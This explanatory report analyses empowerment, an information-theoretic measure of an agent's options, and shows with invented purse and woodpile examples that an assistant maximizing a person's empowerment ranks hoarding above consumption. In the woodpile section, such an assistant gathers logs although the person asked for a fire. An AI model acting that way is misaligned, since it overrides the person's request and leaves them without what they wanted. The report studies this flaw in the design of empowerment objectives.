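# Why spending and consumption count as lost options in measures of empowerment

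## Empowerment, reachable outcomes and what is meant by consumption

Empowerment measures how much an agent could affect what it will later observe. An agent here is anything that acts and perceives, such as a person, an animal, a robot or a computer program. Each situation has an empowerment value in bits, which is high if the agent could bring about many different futures and zero if nothing it does would make a difference it could notice. The measure's inventors wanted a general motive for animals and machines that have no particular task. Some researchers now use it as the target for an assistant, an artificial agent that acts on behalf of a person and is scored on that person's empowerment instead of its own.

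A person with money, time or materials can reach many outcomes, and using these resources up usually rules some out. An assistant that maximizes the person's empowerment can therefore favor gathering resources over using them, whatever the person wants. Whether it does depends on details of the definition, such as the time horizon and which outcomes count as different.

### The channel from actions to observations

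A state describes the situation at one moment, such as where the agent stands, what it holds and which doors are locked. At each time step the agent takes one action and the world moves to a new state, sometimes partly by chance. The horizon, written n, is the number of future time steps the measure covers.

*All Else Being Equal Be Empowered* (Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv, 2005) draws on Claude Shannon's theory of communication, in which a sender puts a signal into a channel and a receiver gets out a signal that noise may have garbled. The paper treats acting as a form of sending. The agent's sequence of n actions, A, is the input, its sensor reading after those n steps, Sₙ, is the output, and the world in between is the channel. If someone could work out much of what the agent had done from the final reading alone, the actions made a large difference to that reading.

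Mutual information puts a number on this. For a starting state s,

I(A; Sₙ | s) = H(Sₙ | s) − H(Sₙ | A, s).

H stands for entropy, the amount of uncertainty in bits; a fair coin toss has one bit. The first term is the uncertainty about the outcome when the agent's actions are unknown. The second is the uncertainty that remains once they are known. The difference is how much knowing the actions reduces uncertainty about the outcome.

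This quantity still depends on how often the agent picks each sequence of actions. An agent that always does the same thing transmits nothing, however much it could have done. Empowerment removes the dependence by taking the most favourable mixture, p(a), of action sequences:

Eₙ(s) = max over p(a) of I(A; Sₙ | s).

Information theorists call this maximum the capacity of the channel.

Suppose an agent has four actions and looks one step ahead. If each action leads to a different outcome, empowerment is calculated with the agent picking all four equally often, since this maximizes the information the action gives about the outcome. The outcome has 2 bits of uncertainty before the action is known and none after, so empowerment is 2 bits. If two actions lead to one outcome and the other two lead to another, the agent can choose between only two outcomes, and empowerment is 1 bit. If every action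 instead produces one of four outcomes at random with equal probability, the outcomes are as varied as in the first case, but the agent's choice doesn't affect them. The uncertainty is 2 bits both before and after the action is known, so empowerment is 2 − 2 = 0 bits.

Taking the maximum over action probabilities matters when many actions lead to the same outcome. *Empowerment for Continuous Agent-Environment Systems* (Jung, Polani and Stone, 2012) gives the example of an agent with a hundred actions, ninety-nine of which have the same result. Choosing all hundred equally often would transmit less than a tenth of a bit, because the one action with a different result would rarely be chosen. Choosing that action half the time gives the maximum of 1 bit, the empowerment of an agent with two distinct choices.

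### Counting outcomes

In a deterministic world, where each sequence of actions has exactly one result, the formula becomes a count. The second term drops out, since nothing remains uncertain once the actions are known. Empowerment is then the largest entropy the outcome can have. An agent that can reach k distinguishable outcomes gets that maximum by choosing one route to each and taking every route with probability 1/k, and the entropy of k equally likely outcomes is log₂ k. So, as Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013), in *Empowerment*, derived, the score in such a world is simply

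Eₙ(s) = log₂ (number of distinguishable outcomes the agent can reach).

An agent's reachable set is the set of outcomes it could still bring about from its present state within the horizon. Empowerment rises by one bit when this set doubles and falls by one bit when it halves. Relative reachability, a related measure, is a penalty equal to the average loss in the reachability of states, compared with a baseline state.

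Each reachable outcome is counted once, however many action sequences lead to it. Klyubin and colleagues placed an agent on an endless square grid, where it could step to any of the four neighbouring cells or stay put. In n steps it can reach 2n² + 2n + 1 cells, which is 5 after one step, 13 after two and 61 after five. Choosing among five actions at each of five steps gives 3,125 possible sequences, but they end in only 61 different cells, so the empowerment score is log₂ 61, or 5.93 bits.

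Outcomes are distinguishable only if the agent's sensors record a difference between them. When the Hertfordshire group put a movable box on the grid and let the agent see it, the score near the box rose as high as 7.79 bits, because the agent could end in the same cell with the box in different positions. When the agent could push the box but not see it, the score stayed at 5.93 bits everywhere. Likewise, if the description of the world includes the number of logs in a store, each number is a separate outcome. Otherwise, the logs affect the score only through what the agent can do with them.

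With a very long horizon, an agent's empowerment can be the same everywhere, which makes it useless for comparing positions. Salge and colleagues point out that in a maze of a hundred cells, an agent that looks a hundred steps ahead can reach every cell from any other, so its empowerment is log₂ 100 wherever it stands.

### Why an idle corkscrew has value

Salge, Glackin and Polani open their survey by asking whether it is better to own a corkscrew or not. Most people would say yes, even with no bottle to open that day, and without working out how their lives would go with and without one. On their account, such judgments have preparedness in common. A person with a sealed bottle and no corkscrew can reach only one outcome, a sealed bottle, and scores 0 bits. With a corkscrew, the bottle can end up sealed or open, so the person scores 1 bit, even if they never open it.

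The idea of empowerment included money from the start. In *Empowerment*, a companion paper from 2005, Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv compared the money in a person's bank account to a chimpanzee's social rank and the sugar around a bacterium. Each provides options, and more money provides more of them. They also cited Othello, where players do well to keep many moves available. From such examples they drew the advice "everything else being equal, keep your options open," which they offered as a rule of thumb for someone who does not know what to do. Everything else is not equal for a person who badly wants a glass of wine, but a machine that maximizes only the empowerment score cannot take that into account.

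### What an agent could do and what it does

Empowerment as the 2005 papers define it is potential empowerment, meaning what an agent could do from a state if it used its actions as informatively as possible, whether or not it actually does. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) describes the maximizing behaviour as a way to score the state, not a model of what the human will do.

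Effective empowerment is the mutual information between actions and later states under the behaviour the agent actually follows, rather than the maximum over all possible behaviours. Over the same actions and horizon, it can therefore never exceed potential empowerment. Ji, Levine and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Empowerment*, explain the difference with a hiker. A hiker seeking potential empowerment climbs to the peak, where every trail is available, and stays there. Effective empowerment is high for a hiker who goes down by different trails at different times.

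Potential and effective empowerment can differ widely. Jung, Polani and Stone computed both for a toy world with three states, one of which is a dead end. From the middle state, an agent has two distinct options at any horizon, so its potential empowerment stays at 1 bit. If it picks at random among its 32 five-step sequences, however, most of them lead to the dead end, and the information its actions carry falls to about 0.2 bits. Strong preferences have a similar effect. Wilson, Albarracin and colleagues (2026), in *Active Inference*, borrow an example from Polani: a footballer with the ball has great potential influence over where it goes next, but in front of an open goal a player who wants to score will do only one thing, so effective empowerment shrinks even though potential empowerment stays high.

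### Rolling horizons and fixed deadlines

An agent that acts on its empowerment must recompute it repeatedly, and it can set the look-ahead in two ways. With a rolling horizon, the look-ahead is the same length at every step. The agent of Jung, Polani and Stone uses this method. At each step it moves to the next state with the highest n-step empowerment, then recalculates from there. With a fixed deadline, the look-ahead gets one step shorter with every step taken. *A Bayesian Framework for Safe Optimal Control of Unknown Systems* (2026) describes a controller that must reach a required yield by a set harvest date and revises its plan every five days. Its first plan covers 25 days, the next 20, and the last 5. Control engineers call these receding and shrinking horizons, and *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) treats them as different problems.

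For the spending of time the difference is large. Take the endless grid again, with five steps to look ahead at the start.

| Steps already taken | Cells in reach, rolling horizon of 5 | Cells in reach, fixed deadline at step 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 61 (5.93 bits) | 61 (5.93 bits) |
| 1 | 61 (5.93 bits) | 41 (5.36 bits) |
| 2 | 61 (5.93 bits) | 25 (4.64 bits) |
| 3 | 61 (5.93 bits) | 13 (3.70 bits) |
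| 4 | 61 (5.93 bits) | 5 (2.32 bits) |
| 5 | 61 (5.93 bits) | 1 (0 bits) |

Under a fixed deadline, the agent loses options at every step, even if it stands still. Under a rolling horizon, it can wait forever without lowering its score, because the time it has left is renewed at each step. Money and logs are not renewed in this way, so using them up can still lower the score.

### From one's own options to another person's

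In the early papers, the agent that acts is also the one whose empowerment is measured. Salge and Polani (2017), in *Empowerment As Replacement for the Three Laws of Robotics*, proposed that a robot should act to keep the empowerment of the human it works with high. The only change to the calculation is that the robot's behaviour becomes part of the environment that determines what the person's actions lead to. For any given robot behaviour, the score is still a maximum over what the person might do, and the robot picks the behaviour that makes this maximum large. A robot that puts a corkscrew within reach of someone with a sealed bottle raises that person's score from 0 bits to 1, and it doesn't need to know whether they want wine.

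Empowerment is attractive as an aim because the assistant does not need to know the person's goals. The usual alternative is to infer those goals from behaviour and help with them, which goes wrong when people act clumsily, change their minds or do not know what they want. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (2024) compares the empowering assistant to a good parent, who equips a child to make decisions and does not prescribe the best outcome. The robots in that work maximize effective empowerment, partly because it is easier to estimate when the programmers have records of what people do but not of everything they could have done. *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (2025) applies the approach to language models, with an assistant that fills in predictable stretches of code and leaves the design decisions to the programmer.

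An agent that hoards for itself bears the consequences, but when an assistant hoards on someone's behalf, that person goes without goods they wanted to use. A measure of empowerment that leaves out goals doesn't record their disappointment. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026) brings goals back in through a different measure, built on goal-attainment capability, which is the discounted probability that a person would reach a given goal if they pursued it.

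### Spending, consumption and investment

Spending is any use of money, time or materials that leaves less of them. Investment is spending that opens further options, such as buying a corkscrew, which lets its owner open bottles they couldn't open before. Consumption is spending for the sake of the use itself, such as drinking the wine, and it opens no further options.

Whether an act counts as consumption or investment depends on what follows from it, not on the type of good. Food eaten by someone close to starving is an investment, because death ends all influence. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv suggest treating every action of a dead agent as having the same effect, which puts its empowerment at zero. The classification also depends on how far ahead the planner looks. Buying a sapling that bears fruit in ten years opens options for a planner who looks fifteen years ahead, but is indistinguishable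 from wasting the money for one who looks only five years ahead.

The T-maze of Wilson and colleagues is a published example that comes close to the contrast between investment and consumption. A simulated agent can go left, go right or visit a cue. One arm, chosen at random, holds cheese and the other gives an electric shock, and the cue shows which is which. At the start, left and right are the same gamble and count as one action, so the agent's one-step empowerment is log₂ 2, or 1 bit. Visiting the cue is an investment, because it uses up a step but makes all three actions distinct, which raises empowerment to log₂ 3, about 1.585 bits. Once the agent has gone to the cheese, its empowerment is 0 bits, even though the cheese was its goal. However, this drop has a special cause, which is that an agent that enters either arm can never leave or see anything new.

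Most consumption is less final than that, since people can still do other things after a meal. Salge, Glackin and Polani warn that a program maximizing empowerment will not seek out a desired state if that state offers little empowerment, but their warning doesn't specify which desired states offer little. The person with the corkscrew and the sealed bottle can keep the bottle sealed or open it, and they open it because they want the wine. How does using that option change their empowerment score?

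## A purse of ten coins: how spending shrinks the set of reachable outcomes

If only the bottle's final state counts, opening it reduces the person's possible outcomes from two to one, so their score falls from 1 bit to 0 no matter how good the wine is.

A purse of coins can show how the loss of options depends on how much a person owns, and whether some kinds of spending remove fewer options than others. A bottle can't show either, because it is only ever sealed or open. The purse below is an example made up for this report, not a published experiment, and its figures come from counting.

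### Counting the shelves

A person has m coins. A shop sells k kinds of goods, such as cups, candles and books, at one coin each. Everything the person buys goes on an initially empty shelf and stays there. The outcome is what the shelf holds at the end, and two outcomes differ if the number of any good differs. For now, no new coins come in and the person has all the time they need to shop. The world is deterministic, so the empowerment score is log₂ of the number of outcomes the person can still reach.

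To count them, lay the coins in a row and place k dividers among them. With three goods, the coins before the first divider buy cups, those between the first and second buy candles, those between the second and third buy books, and any coins after the third stay in the purse. Each arrangement matches exactly one affordable shelf. The row has m + k places, and choosing which k of them hold dividers settles the rest, so

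number of shelves = C(m + k, k) = (m + k)! / (m! k!).

With ten coins and three kinds of goods this is C(13, 3) = 286 shelves, or 8.16 bits.

Now the person spends one coin on a meal and eats it, so the meal never reaches the shelf and nine coins remain. The person can now reach C(12, 3) = 220 shelves, or 7.78 bits, which is 0.38 bits less than before. The 66 lost shelves are the ones that hold exactly ten goods, which nine coins can't buy.

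Dividing the count for m coins by the count for m − 1 coins leaves (m + k)/m, because everything else cancels. The loss from spending one coin on a meal is therefore

log₂((m + k)/m) = log₂(1 + k/m) bits.

| Coins before the meal | Shelves before | Shelves after | Loss in bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 286 | 220 | 0.38 |
| 7 | 120 | 84 | 0.51 |
| 5 | 56 | 35 | 0.68 |
| 3 | 20 | 10 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 10 | 4 | 1.32 |
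| 1 | 4 | 1 | 2.00 |

A person who spends their last coin loses 2 bits, because with it they could still have a cup, a candle, a book or nothing, and without it they can only have nothing. A person with a thousand coins loses only about 0.004 bits by buying a meal. Most people also guard their last coin more closely than their first, so up to this point the score resembles ordinary prudence.

Other features of the formula are harder to defend. The loss depends on the number of coins and the number of goods on sale, but not on how hungry the person is, and it grows as the shop adds goods. If the shop stocked a hundred kinds instead of three, buying the same meal from the same purse of ten would reduce the person's options by log₂ 11, or 3.46 bits, even if the person had no interest in the other ninety-seven.

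### A meal, a lost coin and a cup

Suppose the coin falls down a drain instead. Nine coins remain, and the person can reach 220 shelves. Or suppose they buy a cup that the shop won't take back. Every shelf they can still reach has at least one cup on it, and they have nine coins to fill the rest, which again gives 220 shelves. The score depends only on how many shelves they can reach, not which ones, so eating, losing a coin and buying a cup each lower it by 0.38 bits.

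*Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence* (2026) describes empowerment as "a measure of possibility, not actual reward." Buying a meal does a person some good and losing the same number of coins down a drain does them none, but empowerment counts both as the same loss because they leave the person with the same possibilities.

The outcome could also record the number of meals eaten, since having eaten is one way for the day to end. Meals are then a fourth kind of good alongside those on the shelf. The person starts with C(14, 4) = 1,001 possible outcomes and has C(13, 4) = 715 after one meal, so the loss rises from 0.38 to 0.49 bits. The loss is larger because recording meals raises the score of a person who could still eat, which makes the coin that would have paid for the meal more valuable to keep.

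A coarser record has the opposite effect. *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence* treats empowerment as relative to a resolution, which is how finely the sensors divide up outcomes. If the record shows only which kinds of goods are on the shelf, and not how many of each, three kinds give 2³ = 8 outcomes, or 3 bits. A person with ten coins can reach all eight, and so can a person with three. Buying meals therefore doesn't reduce empowerment until the person has three coins left. The next meal reduces the count from eight to seven, because they can no longer afford one of each kind.

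### Refunds, tools and income

A purchase removes no options if the person can undo it. If the shop takes the cup back for the full coin, a person who has bought one can still reach all 286 shelves, so the score stays the same. In *A Measure of Decision Flexibility*, Mandelbaum (2013) similarly contrasts capital locked in for a long term, which is inflexible, with adaptive investments, which the owner can easily shift when markets change.

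Even without a refund, buying a cup can remove fewer options than buying a meal. The count of 220 assumed that goods stay on the shelf. If the person may throw the cup away, they can also reach the 55 cupless shelves of up to nine goods, which brings the total to 275 and shrinks the loss to 0.06 bits. Eating a meal can't be undone, so under these rules an assistant scored on the count would prefer buying durable goods to buying food.

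Some purchases are investments, because they increase the number of reachable outcomes. Suppose knitting needles cost one coin and let their owner make scarves from one coin's worth of wool each, and the needles don't go on the shelf. A person who buys them has nine coins and four kinds of goods to choose from, which gives C(13, 4) = 715 shelves, or 9.48 bits. That is 1.32 bits more than the 286 shelves they could reach without needles.

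In general, if a person has m coins and k kinds of goods are on sale, buying a one-coin tool that adds another kind changes the count from C(m + k, k) to C(m + k, k + 1), which multiplies it by m/(k + 1). The count therefore rises only if m exceeds k + 1. With three goods on sale, buying the needles raises the count for a person with five coins and leaves it at 35 shelves for a person with four. For a person with three coins, it falls from 20 shelves to 15, because the two coins left are too few to make use of the wider choice.

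Income can also cancel the loss. Suppose the purse holds at most ten coins, one coin arrives every evening, and any coin that doesn't fit is lost. A person who starts with a full purse will have ten coins the next morning whether or not they spend one on lunch, so any score that depends only on that morning's situation must be the same in both cases. A person who starts with seven coins will have eight the next morning if they skip lunch and seven if they buy it. Counting only what the morning's purse could buy, that is 165 shelves against 120, a difference of 0.46 bits. An assistant that maximized this count would save until the purse was full, and only then would it be indifferent to buying lunch.

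*Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a similar pattern for energy. An agent with little energy is less sure what its actions will lead to, which lowers its empowerment, and food or a charging pad restores it. The agent therefore has a motive to avoid low-energy states. By the same reasoning as for the full purse, using energy next to a charging pad would reduce its empowerment very little.

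### How far ahead the count looks

So far the person has had unlimited time to shop. Suppose instead that they can make one purchase per step and we count only the shelves they can reach within n steps. They can then buy at most n goods, or m if they run out of money first, so the number of reachable shelves is C(j + k, k), where j is the smaller of m and n.

With ten coins, three kinds of goods and four steps, a person can reach C(7, 3) = 35 outcomes. If the horizon rolls, the person again has four steps ahead after each meal, and spending a coin reduces the count only when it leaves fewer coins than steps. The first meal leaves nine coins, more than the person can spend in four steps, so the count is still 35. It stays at 35 through the sixth meal. The seventh takes the purse from four coins to three and the count from 35 to 20, a loss of 0.81 bits.

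*Keep Your Options Open* (Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv, 2008) gives the general rule that the measure detects only features of the environment that the agent's actions can reach within the time horizon. A person who can't spend all the money in their bank account before the horizon ends therefore has just as many options if the balance is slightly lower. With a four-step horizon, a purse of four coins and a purse of four thousand have the same score, much as every cell in the small maze has the same score with a hundred-step horizon.

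A short horizon therefore removes the bias against buying meals, but it also removes any objection to waste, since losing six coins down a drain lowers empowerment as little as spending them on six meals. *The Conditions of Physical Embodiment Enable Generalization and Care* (2025) warns that short-term empowerment will in general lead to different actions than long-term empowerment. A public dispute about the bias is partly over how far ahead a real assistant would look, and whether that would be far enough for a bank balance to matter.

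Like the sapling that takes ten years to bear fruit, a bank deposit adds options only if the horizon is long enough to include the return. Suppose a person deposits one of their ten coins in a bank that returns two after five days, and shops only once, at the end of the horizon. With a four-day horizon, the deposited coin counts as lost, and the number of reachable outcomes falls from 286 to 220. With a five-day horizon, the person has eleven coins to spend, and the number rises from 286 to 364.

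Some recent methods have no sharp cut-off. *Scaling Empowered Agents* (Ji, Lin and colleagues, 2026) defines empowerment by the influence of an agent's behaviour on its state at a randomly chosen future time, with later times less likely. If that time is four steps away on average, there is about a 7.5% chance that it is ten or more steps away, and only then could a tenth coin have made a difference to the shelf. Under this definition, spending the first of ten coins on a meal does reduce empowerment, but only slightly.

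### Time runs out as well

Under a fixed deadline, waiting shrinks the set of reachable outcomes, as it did on the endless grid. With ten coins and four steps left, the person can reach 35 shelves. If they wait one step, they can reach only 20 in the remaining three. Waiting therefore loses them 0.81 bits, the same as spending the coin that took the purse from four coins to three.

An assistant has to compare the count after a meal with the count after waiting, rather than the count before the meal, because time passes either way. The next table shows this comparison for three kinds of goods, with one purchase per step.

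| Coins | Steps ahead | Shelves now | Fixed deadline: wait | Fixed deadline: eat | Rolling horizon: wait | Rolling horizon: eat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4 | 35 | 20 | 20 | 35 | 35 |
| 4 | 4 | 35 | 20 | 20 | 35 | 20 |
| 3 | 4 | 20 | 20 | 10 | 20 | 10 |
| 10 | 20 | 286 | 286 | 220 | 286 | 220 |

When the person has more coins than steps, as in the top row, an assistant has no reason to prefer waiting to eating. Under a fixed deadline, eating is worse than waiting only if the person has fewer coins than steps. With a rolling horizon, it is also worse when the two are equal. In both cases, the assistant has the full bias against eating when the person has little money and a long time to plan for.

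### Why using an option never raises the count

The purse is a special case of something that holds in every deterministic world with a fixed deadline. Let R(s) be the agent's reachable set in state s, with the deadline as the horizon. The agent takes some action a and arrives in state s′. Take any outcome in R(s′). Some plan leads to it from s′. But then the plan "do a, then follow that plan" leads to it from s, and finishes by the same deadline. So the outcome was already in R(s). Since this goes for every outcome in R(s′),

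R(s′) ⊆ R(s), and hence log₂ |R(s′)| ≤ log₂ |R(s)|.

The argument doesn't depend on money or on the kind of action, so it applies to eating, buying, waiting and working. The number of reachable outcomes stays the same if the action leaves all of them reachable, as with the refundable cup, and otherwise it falls.

Buying the needles also reduces the number of reachable shelves, even though the count rose from 286 to 715. The figure of 286 assumes that no needles are on sale. If they are on sale, the person can already plan to buy them, so the first count should include the scarves they could then make. They can reach 286 shelves without needles and 715 with them, and 220 shelves are on both lists, so the starting figure is 286 + 715 − 220 = 781. Buying the needles lowers it to 715. Under a fixed deadline, any apparent gain comes either from luck or from an option that the first count left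 out.

As an odd consequence, an agent that always moves to the next state with the highest count never buys the needles if it has unlimited time and they stay on sale. Waiting keeps 781 shelves reachable and buying leaves 715, so the agent keeps its option to invest just as it keeps the coin.

A deadline changes the maximizer's choice. With ten coins, one purchase per step and a deadline four steps away, the person starts with 50 reachable shelves, including those the needles make possible. Waiting leaves 25 and buying the needles leaves 35, so buying is now the better move. The subset argument is therefore consistent with a maximizer buying things, although the maximizer can only choose how many reachable shelves to lose.

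The proof requires a fixed deadline. A rolling horizon lets the agent in s′ act one step later than the agent in s could, so it may reach outcomes that were previously too far off, and the count can rise. If the person has another four steps after buying the needles, they can reach C(8, 4) = 70 shelves, up from 50, so a maximizer with a rolling horizon would buy the needles immediately.

Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, uses the same subset relation to define power. An agent chooses among lotteries, which are probability distributions over final outcomes. One position gives more power than another if it offers all of the other's lotteries plus some more. He proves that an agent with randomly generated goals is more likely than not to choose the more powerful of two such positions. He gives money as an example of an all-purpose resource that may widen the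 range of lotteries in every direction, although he says that this involves "quite a bit of idealization."

Tarsney also grants that in real choices, one set of reachable outcomes rarely contains the other, because most actions rule out something that the alternatives leave open. A person who buys the needles gains 495 shelves with scarves on them but gives up the 66 shelves that hold ten cups, candles and books. Neither set contains the other, so by his simplest definition neither position has more power. Counting shelves still puts buying the needles ahead, 715 to 286, but it gives every shelf equal weight, even if nobody wants the scarves and somebody wants the books.

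The agents in Tarsney's proof value a position by the best lottery it offers them. Like the logarithm of a count, that value can't rise when the set of lotteries shrinks, but it stays the same as long as the agent moves towards what it wants most. A hungry person who eats loses only alternatives they had less use for, yet the logarithm falls with every alternative that disappears. This further difference explains much of the trouble with counting a meal as a loss, which measures built on goals try to fix.

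### When chance plays a part

In a noisy world, an action can have several results, so counting outcomes is no longer enough. The agent may also be closed-loop, choosing each action based on what it has observed so far. The 2005 formula is open-loop, meaning that the agent fixes its whole sequence of actions in advance.

Philippe Capdepuy extended empowerment to closed-loop agents in a 2011 thesis, whose definition Lucas and Precup (2026), in *A Bellman Optimality Equation for Plasticity*, restate. It replaces mutual information with directed information, which adds up, step by step, how much the actions taken so far tell about the next observation, given all the earlier observations. For actions A₁ to Aₙ and states S₁ to Sₙ that the agent can see,

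I(A → S) = Σₜ I(A₁, …, Aₜ ; Sₜ | S₀, …, Sₜ₋₁).

The closed-loop capacity is the largest value of this sum over all ways of reacting to events. *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment* (2025) treats directed information as the right starting point for defining empowerment because it is general. The sum covers the whole path, not just its end, so an agent also scores higher if it can take different routes to the same place. With three goods and the choice to wait, four steps allow 4⁴ = 256 different histories, or 8 bits, but only 35 different shelves.

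A noisy version of the subset argument follows from a recursion that Tiomkin and Tishby (2017), in *A Unified Bellman Equation for Causal Information and Value*, derived. Directed information splits into the information from the first step and the expected information from all later steps. Write Cₙ(s) for the closed-loop capacity with n steps to go. Then

Cₙ(s) = max over p(a) of { I(A; S′ | s) + E[Cₙ₋₁(S′)] },

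where S′ is the next state and E stands for the average over chance. The maximum covers every way of choosing the first action, including the policy of always taking one particular action a. An agent whose first action is certain transmits nothing by it, so the first term is zero for that policy, and what remains is the expected capacity afterwards. The maximum can't be lower than this, so for every action a,

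Cₙ(s) ≥ E[Cₙ₋₁(S′) | s, a].

Whatever the agent does, its capacity after the action is on average no higher than before.

A lucky purchase can raise empowerment even when the purchase lowers it on average. Suppose the person with ten coins can first buy a lottery ticket or keep their money, and then place one large order at the shop. The ticket costs one coin and has a one in ten chance of paying thirty. Keeping the money leaves 8.16 bits. A losing ticket leaves nine coins and 7.78 bits, and a winning one leaves thirty-nine coins and 13.49 bits, so buying a ticket leaves 8.35 bits on average. Before the first move, the best mixture of the two choices gives log₂(2^8.16 + 2^8.35), or 9.26 bits, which is far below the winner's 13.49 but above the average of 8.35.

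The result holds for bits but not for the number of shelves. The ticket raises the average number of shelves the person can reach from 286 with ten coins to 1,346, because the rare win makes more than eleven thousand reachable.

It also needs the sum over the whole path. Suppose the shop carries cups, candles and books, but each day it randomly runs out of one, and the person sees what is left and picks one item. Once they know which two remain, their capacity is 1 bit. Before that, someone who prefers cups, then candles, will end up with a cup two times out of three and a candle otherwise, so the final item only partly reveals what they were trying to do. The capacity measured from the final item alone is therefore 0.67 bits at first, and it rises to 1 bit without any action from the person. If the record also shows which good was missing, the capacity is 1 bit both before and after. Ruiz-Serra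 and colleagues use the whole-path form and show that it is never lower than either the open-loop value or the value based on the final state.

Tiomkin and Tishby used their measure, with an unlimited horizon, to look for the best site for a firehouse on a grid of city blocks. The highest-scoring blocks were roughly those with the shortest average distance to all the others. An engine that drives to a fire at the edge of the city therefore lowers its score, even though no deadline is approaching. It can recover the loss by driving home, but someone with no income who has spent a coin on a meal cannot get the coin back.

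### Plans fixed in advance

The general result fails for open-loop capacity, as a two-step example shows. A person has two coins. A shop has a left and a right drawer, one holding cups and the other candles, and a coin toss decides which is which. In the morning the person either buys a meal or waits. At noon the shop posts a notice saying what each drawer holds. In the afternoon the person pays one coin to take an item from one of the drawers. The final reading shows only whether that item is a cup or a candle.

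Whether the plan fixed in the morning is "left" or "right", the result is a cup half the time and a candle half the time. The result therefore carries no information about the plan, so the open-loop capacity is 0 bits. After noon the person knows what each drawer holds and can choose between a cup and a candle, which is 1 bit. Their score rises from 0 to 1 even if they spent one of their two coins in the meantime.

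The closed-loop capacity is also 1 bit in the morning, because it includes the plan "read the notice, then choose". At noon the person gained information that the morning's calculation could not use, but their real options did not improve. Klyubin and colleagues acknowledge that the agent in their formula selects its actions "blindly", and they show that knowing the context never lowers the capacity and may raise it. The example depends on the final reading leaving out the notice. If the reading also showed what each drawer had held, an observer could work out which one the person had opened, and the score would be 1 bit from the start.

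Researchers have disagreed about how often this matters. Salge and colleagues reported that Capdepuy had found a case where feedback raises empowerment, but they expected it to make little difference in most scenarios and to require much more computation. *Variational Intrinsic Control* (2016) found a large difference in a grid world. If an agent at the centre followed a fixed plan, its risk of being reset grew rapidly with the length of the plan. The centre therefore scored poorly when empowerment was measured with fixed plans, and the best place was inside a corridor in the corner. When the plans could react to events, empowerment at the centre grew with the length of the plan, and the agent preferred to stay there.

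The choice of formula can change whether spending counts as a gain or a loss. An open-loop assistant may score a meal as a gain because useful news arrives while the person is eating. It would score waiting just as highly if the same news arrived then, so the meal itself adds nothing to the score.

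## An assistant at a woodpile: why gathering outranks lighting the fire

In the purse example, the person chose what to buy, and the empowerment score only measured the result. An assistant that maximizes a person's score makes some of those choices for them, so what the person gets depends on how the score ranks the assistant's possible actions.

The woodpile, like the purse, is an invented example, and it shows the ranking in a simple case. A person owns ten logs. Each log can become a stool, a chair or a bench, and the outcome is the set of furniture the person ends up with. Burning a log in the stove gives an evening's warmth but no furniture.

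The person has asked for a fire. The assistant has one turn, in which it can gather another log, idle, or light the fire. Afterwards the person has all the time they need to use the remaining logs. Logs replace the coins and furniture replaces the goods on the shelf, so the counting formula for the purse applies unchanged.

| Assistant's action | Logs afterwards | Sets of furniture in reach | Score |
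|---|---|---|---|
| Gather a log | 11 | 364 | 8.51 bits |
| Idle | 10 | 286 | 8.16 bits |
| Light the fire | 9 | 220 | 7.78 bits |

The fire comes last, behind doing nothing at all.

With m logs in the pile, gathering multiplies the count by (m + 4)/(m + 1) and burning multiplies it by m/(m + 3). The first factor is always above 1 and the second is always below 1, so gathering ranks above burning for every pile. Neither factor depends on the temperature of the room or the person's request, so the assistant fetches another log whether the person is cold or only likes looking at a fire.

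The next evening it makes the same comparison with eleven logs and gathers again. It stops only if its look-ahead is limited. Suppose the person can use one log per turn and the assistant always looks 20 turns ahead. It then gathers until the pile holds 20 logs. As with the purse, more logs would add nothing to the score, so the assistant could burn a twenty-first log without lowering the score, but it would have no reason to prefer the fire to doing nothing.

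The ranking can change if the person may freeze to death tonight without a fire, since death ends all their options and scores 0 bits. If the assistant averages the score over survival and death, then with ten logs it lights the fire once the risk of death exceeds 8.5%. With a hundred logs, a risk of about 0.5% is enough. With a single log it never prefers the fire, because a survivor with no logs can make no furniture and also scores 0 bits. The score counts only the logs in hand, and one that included logs gathered later would give the survivor a higher score.

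### What warmth would have to be worth

A designer could try to correct the ranking by adding a bonus for warmth. Du, Tiomkin and colleagues (2020), in *AvE*, trained assistants on a sum of this form:

total reward = ordinary reward + c × the person's empowerment,

where c sets how much empowerment counts. They meant the ordinary part for matters that do not depend on the person's goal, such as a robot's need to avoid collisions, but warmth could go there too. With c set to 1, the bonus for a fire has to exceed the gap between gathering and burning, which is

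log₂[(m + 4)(m + 3) / ((m + 1)m)] bits.

| Logs in the pile | Bonus needed to beat gathering | Bonus needed to beat idling | Gap between gathering and burning, in sets of furniture |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.32 bits | 2.00 bits | 9 |
| 3 | 1.81 bits | 1.00 bits | 25 |
| 10 | 0.73 bits | 0.38 bits | 144 |
| 30 | 0.27 bits | 0.14 bits | 1,024 |
| 100 | 0.085 bits | 0.043 bits | 10,404 |

The assistant needs a bonus about 39 times as large to light a fire for someone with one log as for someone with a hundred. Its bias against lighting the fire is therefore stronger the less wood a person has.

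The logarithm causes this pattern. In plain outcomes, shown in the last column, the gap grows with the pile, so an assistant that maximized the plain count would be most reluctant to burn a rich person's logs. In *Learning Altruistic Behaviours in Reinforcement Learning without External Rewards*, Franzmeyer, Malinowski and Henriques (2021) trained some assistants this way, using "discrete choice", the number of states another agent can reach, without taking a logarithm. The plain count and its logarithm both rank the fire last, but no single bonus suits both.

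A fixed bonus also doesn't suit every pile. If the bonus for a fire is 1 bit, the assistant lights one for anyone with seven or more logs and gathers for anyone with fewer. A person with ten logs gets a fire every evening until six logs are left, and then every second evening, because the assistant has to replace the seventh log before each fire. If the bonus is 0.1 bits, the threshold is 85 logs, and a person who starts with one waits through 84 turns of gathering. A fixed bonus therefore forces people to keep a reserve, and the designer may have set its size without meaning to.

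The bonus could instead vary with how cold the person is and how much they want a fire. That would work, but the assistant would have to learn what the person wants, and empowerment was appealing because it didn't require that knowledge.

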